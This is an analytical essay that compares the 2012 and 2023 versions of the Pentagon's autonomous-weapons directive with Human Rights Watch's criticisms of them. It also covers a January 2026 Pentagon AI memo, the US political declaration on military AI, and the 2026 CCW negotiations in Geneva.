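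Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to destroy a rocket launcher. The drone hits the launcher, but the blast brings down the house next door and kills four people. The strike seems to be an unintended engagement under the 2012 wording, because the force resulted in damage to people whom nobody meant to target. It does not fit the main part of the 2023 definition, because the force was "against" the launcher.

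The strike may still fit the rest of the definition. Both versions include "unacceptable levels of collateral damage" beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Human Rights Watch quoted this clause in 2013 but omitted it in 2023, which made the change look bigger than it was. If the four deaths exceed those limits, the strike counts as an unintended engagement under either version. If the commander foresaw them and they were lawful, the 2023 wording leaves them out. The 2012 wording arguably included them, although the word "unacceptable" suggests that its drafters did not mean to include lawful collateral damage either.

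Human Rights Watch therefore went too far when it wrote that the policy would take no steps to avoid a weapon that damaged civilian infrastructure and so harmed civilians. The 2023 checklist for senior review also requires officials to verify that a weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". The official who claimed to have broadened the definition was also partly right. A missile that locked onto an airliner and missed would count now, but it would not have counted under the 2012 definition, which required damage.

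### Failure and testing

The 2023 directive also added a sentence explaining that, to minimise failure, the Pentagon must reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and that this does not mean "never engaging targets". Human Rights Watch objected that never engaging may be right if a weapon targets people or lacks meaningful human control. This addition probably deserved more attention than the change from "shall" to "will", because it makes safety a trade-off against the mission and leaves "acceptable" as undefined as "appropriate".

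Both versions list many possible causes of failure. Some are ordinary faults, such as human error, malfunctions and mistakes in the software. Others are enemy actions, such as jamming, decoys, cyber attacks and tampering with the supply chain. The list ends with "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom Human Rights Watch cited in 2013, argued that developers have little control over most of these causes and that the list therefore shows "the weakness of the whole enterprise". Human Rights Watch itself saw the list only as a reminder of the dangers, not as a flaw in the directive.

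The directive requires realistic tests to show that a weapon works as expected "against adaptive adversaries", meaning opponents who change their behaviour in response to it. Human Rights Watch doubted that anyone could recreate such conditions, and thought it very difficult, if not impossible, to prove in advance that a fully autonomous weapon would always protect civilians as the law requires. It added that fights between robots are inherently unpredictable, so even a weapon that attacks only equipment could harm civilians in unforeseen ways.

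No test could cover "all circumstances", and the directive does not ask for that. But the point about adaptive enemies is sound. Testers can try only the tricks they think of, and an enemy who has watched the weapon fight may think of others. The 2023 directive partly addresses this by requiring the Pentagon, after the first round of tests, to collect data, monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings and test again when the software changes. Before the weapon is fielded, the senior reviewers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

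It is less certain that programme offices will do this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The survey measured the projects against a 2021 memo on responsible AI, not the directive, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, the directive relies on that kind of monitoring to catch problems that the tests miss.

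Human Rights Watch welcomed one of the 2023 additions to the directive. The 2012 version limited the time an attack may take, and the new version also limits the attack to the intended geographic area and adds other limits on the conditions of use. Human Rights Watch described this addition as a condition for entering formal development, but it also appears in the general policy for all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Under the new limits, a drone that drifts out of its assigned valley should break off its attack or ask for instructions. But the directive sets no maximum area or duration, so a commander could assign the drone a whole province for a week.

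### The January 2026 memo

In *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing*, a statement published on 3 March 2026, Human Rights Watch warned that a Pentagon memo on AI from January had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment.

The warning came during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens. On 27 February the Pentagon rejected those limits, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that Anthropic be labelled a "supply chain risk". He quickly signed a deal with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use" of its products. Anthropic's limit on weapons was stricter than the Pentagon's own directive, which does not forbid any type of autonomous weapon.

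The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Pentagon, issued the memo under Hegseth's name on 9 January. Its six public pages do not mention Directive 3000.09 or human judgment, and they revoke neither. A strategy memo does not cancel a directive by leaving it out, though outsiders cannot check the memo's classified annex.

Later events also suggest that the directive stayed in force. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still described it as US policy on 26 March, and in June the White House ordered the Pentagon to update it, which would make little sense if the Pentagon had already dropped its main requirement. A quiet repeal would also have been difficult, because the defence act for 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons.

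Human Rights Watch had better grounds for its broader worry about the memo. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and he listed testing and evaluation among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". He also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements that are not in statute. The directive is not a statute, but it has its own waiver procedure, and Hegseth did not explain in the memo how that procedure relates to the board's power.

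The memo could also change what the directive requires without amending it. Under the directive, AI in weapons must follow the Pentagon's Responsible AI strategy, and Hegseth ordered officials to align all existing AI guidance with his memo. He also gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into its contracts for AI services. Because the judgment standard is Pentagon policy and not law, a supplier that accepts those terms would probably have no contractual ground to object if the Pentagon later abandoned the standard.

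## The US political declaration and the case for a treaty

The United States has offered its Pentagon policies to other countries as a model but has opposed the treaty that Human Rights Watch wants. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular arms through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so any one state can block an agreement.

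### From a code of conduct to a declaration

In December 2021, the US official Josh Dorosin told a CCW meeting in Geneva that a "non-binding code of conduct" was the best way to make progress, according to Packet Storm's *US Rejects Calls For Regulating Or Banning Killer Robots*. The code would have guided how countries develop and use autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch noted in its 2023 review that the proposal won little support.

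The State Department then took a broader proposal outside the CCW. On 16 February 2023, three weeks after the Pentagon issued its new directive, Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit on military AI in The Hague. The declaration covers all military AI, including software that does not fire weapons. Breaking Defense's *'Not the right time'* (2023) reported that a Pentagon spokesperson listed Directive 3000.09 among the declaration's sources.

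Countries that endorse the declaration agree that they should:

- review the legality of their military AI;
- have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, including weapons;
- train the people who use it;
- give each system a well-defined purpose and test it throughout its life;
- be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The Pentagon's directive already contained versions of all five. But the declaration omits the provisions that make the directive a restraint. It does not list weapons that need special approval, specify which officials must sign, or distinguish between weapons that target people and weapons that target equipment.

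The State Department revised the declaration in November 2023 and removed two important passages. The first was a clause on keeping "human control and involvement" in decisions about nuclear weapons. The United States had already made that promise in its own nuclear policy, but other endorsing states no longer had to make it. The second was the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Human Rights Watch had criticised as too vague. The clause on the people who develop and use military AI had included that phrase, but the November version requires only "appropriate care", an even vaguer standard.

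The new version was easier to sign, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November that 32 states had endorsed it, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The total soon reached 47, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, written for the Pentagon's news service. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) put the total at 54 by March 2024. It also reported that the State Department had hosted the endorsing states' first meeting, where they planned three working groups. Russia and China were not among the 54. It is unclear how much of this work has continued under the Trump administration.

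Human Rights Watch rejected the declaration on the day of its launch. Mary Wareham, the group's arms advocacy director, said this was no time to "tinker with flawed political declarations" and that the United States should help negotiate new law, Gizmodo reported. She pointed out that US officials, after a decade of opposing any negotiations, were presenting the declaration as an interim step.

Wareham was right to doubt that the United States saw the declaration as a step towards a treaty, which it still opposed in November 2026. But the declaration does not seem to have drawn other governments away from a treaty. Austria agreed to help chair one of the declaration's working groups, and in 2026 it was one of seven countries that proposed treaty negotiations.

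### Why Human Rights Watch wants binding law

Human Rights Watch argues that countries abandon voluntary restraint when their rivals arm. It made this point about the directive in 2013, and Human Rights Watch (2024) listed an arms race and the spread of autonomous weapons among the security risks it described to the UN Secretary-General. In June 2026, the White House ordered a rewrite of the directive, partly in response to rivals, which supports the argument.

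Fear of rivals can also lead states to leave treaties. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines because of the threat from Russia. But the treaty slowed their exit by requiring them to give six months' notice and explain their reasons to the other members, whereas the Pentagon can replace a directive whenever it chooses.

Another argument for a treaty is that the declaration's standards are vague enough to allow weapons they appear to restrict. Suppose a government buys a drone that hunts armed men in a valley. Its lawyers review the drone, a general oversees the programme, the crews train, the engineers test it and everyone knows how to switch it off. The government has met the declaration's requirements, even though the drone still chooses which men to kill. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association also told Breaking Defense that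 a state could endorse the principles and then violate them "with impunity".

A treaty could be just as vague, of course. "Meaningful human control" needs a definition before it can restrain anyone, and Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with the Clinic, goes some way towards one. It divides control into three components:

- The operator understands how the weapon works.
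- The weapon is predictable and reliable, and the operator can intervene.
- The weapon has limits on where and for how long it operates, and on what it can target.

Negotiators could draft rules from this list, but they would still have to decide how large an area is too large and how many seconds an operator needs.

The claim that only binding law can constrain all states is the weakest part of the argument, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. A treaty could still put pressure on states that don't join by making a weapon harder to export or to use alongside allies. That pressure is a reason to want a treaty, but it is much weaker than binding Russia or the United States to the same rules as Austria.

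### The case for voluntary norms

The State Department told Breaking Defense in March 2023 that it was "not the right time" to negotiate, because governments still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing. They do disagree. A broad enough definition would include old landmines, while China has proposed one that covers only indiscriminate lethal weapons that nobody supervises or can shut off. But negotiators usually settle definitions during negotiations. The Pentagon has also regulated autonomous weapons since 2012 with a definition close to the one Human Rights Watch now uses, which covers weapons that select and engage targets by processing sensor data.

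US officials also said that a treaty on weapons would be too narrow because it would not cover dangers such as a human attacking a hospital that an intelligence program mistook for a military base. This argument supports having the declaration, but it is a poor reason to oppose a treaty. The Pentagon called the declaration a complement to the separate US proposals on autonomous weapons.

The humanitarian argument is harder to answer. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States warned that new bans could hold back precise "smart" weapons and leave armies using "dumb" ones that kill more civilians. Suppose an army must clear gunmen from the edge of a village and can use either artillery or an autonomous drone that recognises rifles. If the drone would kill fewer civilians than the artillery, more civilians would die if it were banned.

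Human Rights Watch doubts that the drone would be that accurate. In 2025 it wrote that a machine seemed unlikely ever to interpret people in context as well as a human does. That forecast is a risky basis for a permanent ban. Human Rights Watch also argues that a weapon that recognises people by weight, heat or sound reduces them to data points and so violates their dignity, however well it performs. Someone who judges weapons by the number of civilians they kill will not accept this argument, and that difference in values is probably the main source of the disagreement about weapons that target people.

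The submission also gives a good example of why control is not enough. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike controls the weapon but exercises little judgment. The example shows that a treaty should require both control and judgment. Human Rights Watch's list already includes the operator's understanding.

#### Does existing law already cover these weapons?

Michael Schmitt, a law-of-war scholar at the US Naval War College, answered *Losing Humanity* in a 2013 article, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. He argued that Human Rights Watch had confused unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of weapons. The law already forbids a weapon that nobody can aim at a specific military target. A weapon that can be aimed but cannot recognise civilians is lawful in some places, such as a remote desert where only enemy tanks are moving, but a commander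 who used it in a city would break existing rules.

The US position at the CCW follows similar reasoning. The United States stresses that the law of war places duties on people and governments, not machines, so a weapon does not need to make legal judgments for its user to obey the law. With six allies, it proposed draft articles in 2023 that would forbid designing autonomous weapons to:

- target civilians or spread terror among them;
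- carry out attacks that would invariably cause excessive civilian harm;
- carry out attacks for which the commanders and operators would not be responsible.

The allies call this a "two-tier" approach, the same structure of prohibitions and regulations that treaty supporters favour. But the drone in the valley could pass every item. The first two restate existing law, and few governments would admit to wanting a weapon that fails the third.

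Schmitt's argument counters the claim in *Losing Humanity* that autonomous weapons could not comply with the law, but it is much weaker against a proposal to change the law. Governments banned blinding lasers through a CCW protocol in 1995, before armies had adopted them, without having to show that every use was already illegal. Human Rights Watch (2021) made such a proposal, arguing that existing law was inadequate and that governments should write new rules. By 2025 it was also relying on human rights law, which governs police forces as well as armies. The US argument is based on the law of war, so it does not address autonomous weapons in policing.

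#### Gradual national policy

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, the law professors who had welcomed the 2012 directive, offered an alternative to a treaty. They wanted the United States to develop standards for its own weapons and share those standards with allies, so that common practice could develop from them. They thought a ban would be hard to verify because a software change could turn a remotely operated weapon into an autonomous one.

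Verification is a serious problem for both of Human Rights Watch's proposed bans. An inspector who examines a drone cannot tell whether its operator will approve each target. Logs of past attacks would help, but an army would have to hand them over.

Their prediction that other countries would follow the American lead has come partly true. Dozens of states endorsed a declaration derived from Pentagon policy, but the declaration was weaker than the policy, and the main rivals of the United States did not endorse it. A government that builds policy gradually can also loosen it gradually, as the Pentagon did when it widened the exemptions in 2023.

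### From one ban to three elements

In 2013 Human Rights Watch wanted an absolute ban on fully autonomous weapons. It was still calling for an "international ban treaty" in 2020, as DIGIT reported, but that October it published a more detailed plan that combined prohibitions with positive obligations, which are rules for the weapons that remain legal. JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls for treaty to ban autonomous weapons* (2020) described the plan as an attempt to prevent the use of all weapons that select targets by sensor. The proposed treaty would cover all of these weapons but ban only some of them.

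By its 2023 review, Human Rights Watch had reduced the plan to three elements, which the table compares with the 2023 directive.

| Treaty element | 2023 directive | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Ban weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment"; some need senior review | Officials can approve a weapon that nobody can stop after launch |
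| Ban autonomous weapons that target people | Senior review | Officials can approve the weapon or, in urgent cases, waive the review |
| Regulate all other autonomous weapons to keep them under meaningful human control | Training, clear controls, realistic tests, limits on time and area | No general duty to let operators intervene; no maximum time or area |

Human Rights Watch correctly concluded that the directive contained neither ban, but acknowledged that several of its requirements could help keep humans involved if the Pentagon applied them properly. The comparison is fair even though the Pentagon cannot write a treaty, because a Secretary of Defense could simply change the directive to forbid the department from building weapons that target people.

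In some ways, Human Rights Watch asked for more with its three elements than with its original single ban. The first element is roughly that ban. The second would also prohibit a sentry gun that picks out intruders while an alert guard watches and can stop it. *Losing Humanity* would not have classed that gun as fully autonomous. The third covers missile defences such as the Phalanx. Human Rights Watch excluded these in 2012 by calling them "automatic", but *A Hazard to Human Rights* describes them as existing weapons with some autonomy. This is better, because a treaty can now regulate the Phalanx without banning it or misclassifying it as a different kind of machine.

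The new position is also closer to the Pentagon's in that both now treat weapons that attack equipment more leniently than weapons that attack people. The 2025 report adds a general duty to keep meaningful human control over any use of force, meant to cover technologies that the other provisions miss.

### How many countries want a treaty?

In 2023 Human Rights Watch counted more than 70 countries that considered a treaty necessary and urgent. Its 2025 report counted at least 129 calling for negotiations. According to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, Stop Killer Robots counted 130 supporters of a binding agreement in November 2026, but only a little over 70 states that had said they were ready to move forward with negotiations. At the midpoint of that month's CCW conference, the campaign counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument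 on autonomous weapons*. These counts all come from organisations that want a treaty, but *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a survey in the American Journal of International Law, also found that a clear majority of states favoured a binding agreement.

A still larger number of states, 152, voted in December 2023 for a UN General Assembly resolution described in Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). The vote is poor evidence of support for a treaty, because the resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report, and the United States voted for it.

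### Geneva, 2026

The CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons held its final session under its existing mandate in early September 2026. Bonnie Docherty, the lead author of *Losing Humanity*, addressed it on 1 September. Three days later, opposition from the United States and Russia was raising doubts about any agreement (Le Poidevin, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, 2026). The group did adopt a report. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text did not fully reflect the group's progress, but called it "a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations".

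The decision then passed to the CCW's review conference, which opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference launch negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failing to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

In a working paper on 4 November, which Edwards summarised, the United States asked for five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. It argued that such an instrument would be quicker to adopt and update than a treaty, and would avoid creating separate rules for the countries that ratified one. The point about speed is reasonable in a field that changes this fast, but it is hard to reconcile with a request for five more years.

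Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the talks for Lex International, a group that supports a treaty. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. By Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets, the sign that delegates had not agreed on them. On Friday and overnight, treaty supporters gave up one phrase after another:

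- A "framework protocol" became a "protocol".
- The protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
- At about 2:00 on Saturday, the text was a plan to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The final agreement gives governments until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus but does not settle whether it will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

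Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, but the objections he reports from the last hours came from Russia. Russian delegates reportedly said they had no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. The United States had helped weaken the text earlier in the week, and nobody found out whether it would have accepted the word "negotiate" if Russia had. The United States got much of what it wanted, with a deadline of two years instead of five.

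Human Rights Watch does not appear to have published a response to the outcome by early December. Stop Killer Robots, the coalition it co-founded, lamented a "watered-down mandate". In 2021, Human Rights Watch had already proposed negotiating a treaty outside the CCW, either through a separate process or through the General Assembly, and in 2025 it asked for a forum that decides by vote. Officials from 96 countries attended the General Assembly's first meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2025, Human Rights Watch (2025) reported. Supporters could probably pass a treaty with both bans there, since no single country would have a veto. But Russia and the United States could refuse to join it, and the Pentagon's directive would remain the main policy on American autonomous weapons.
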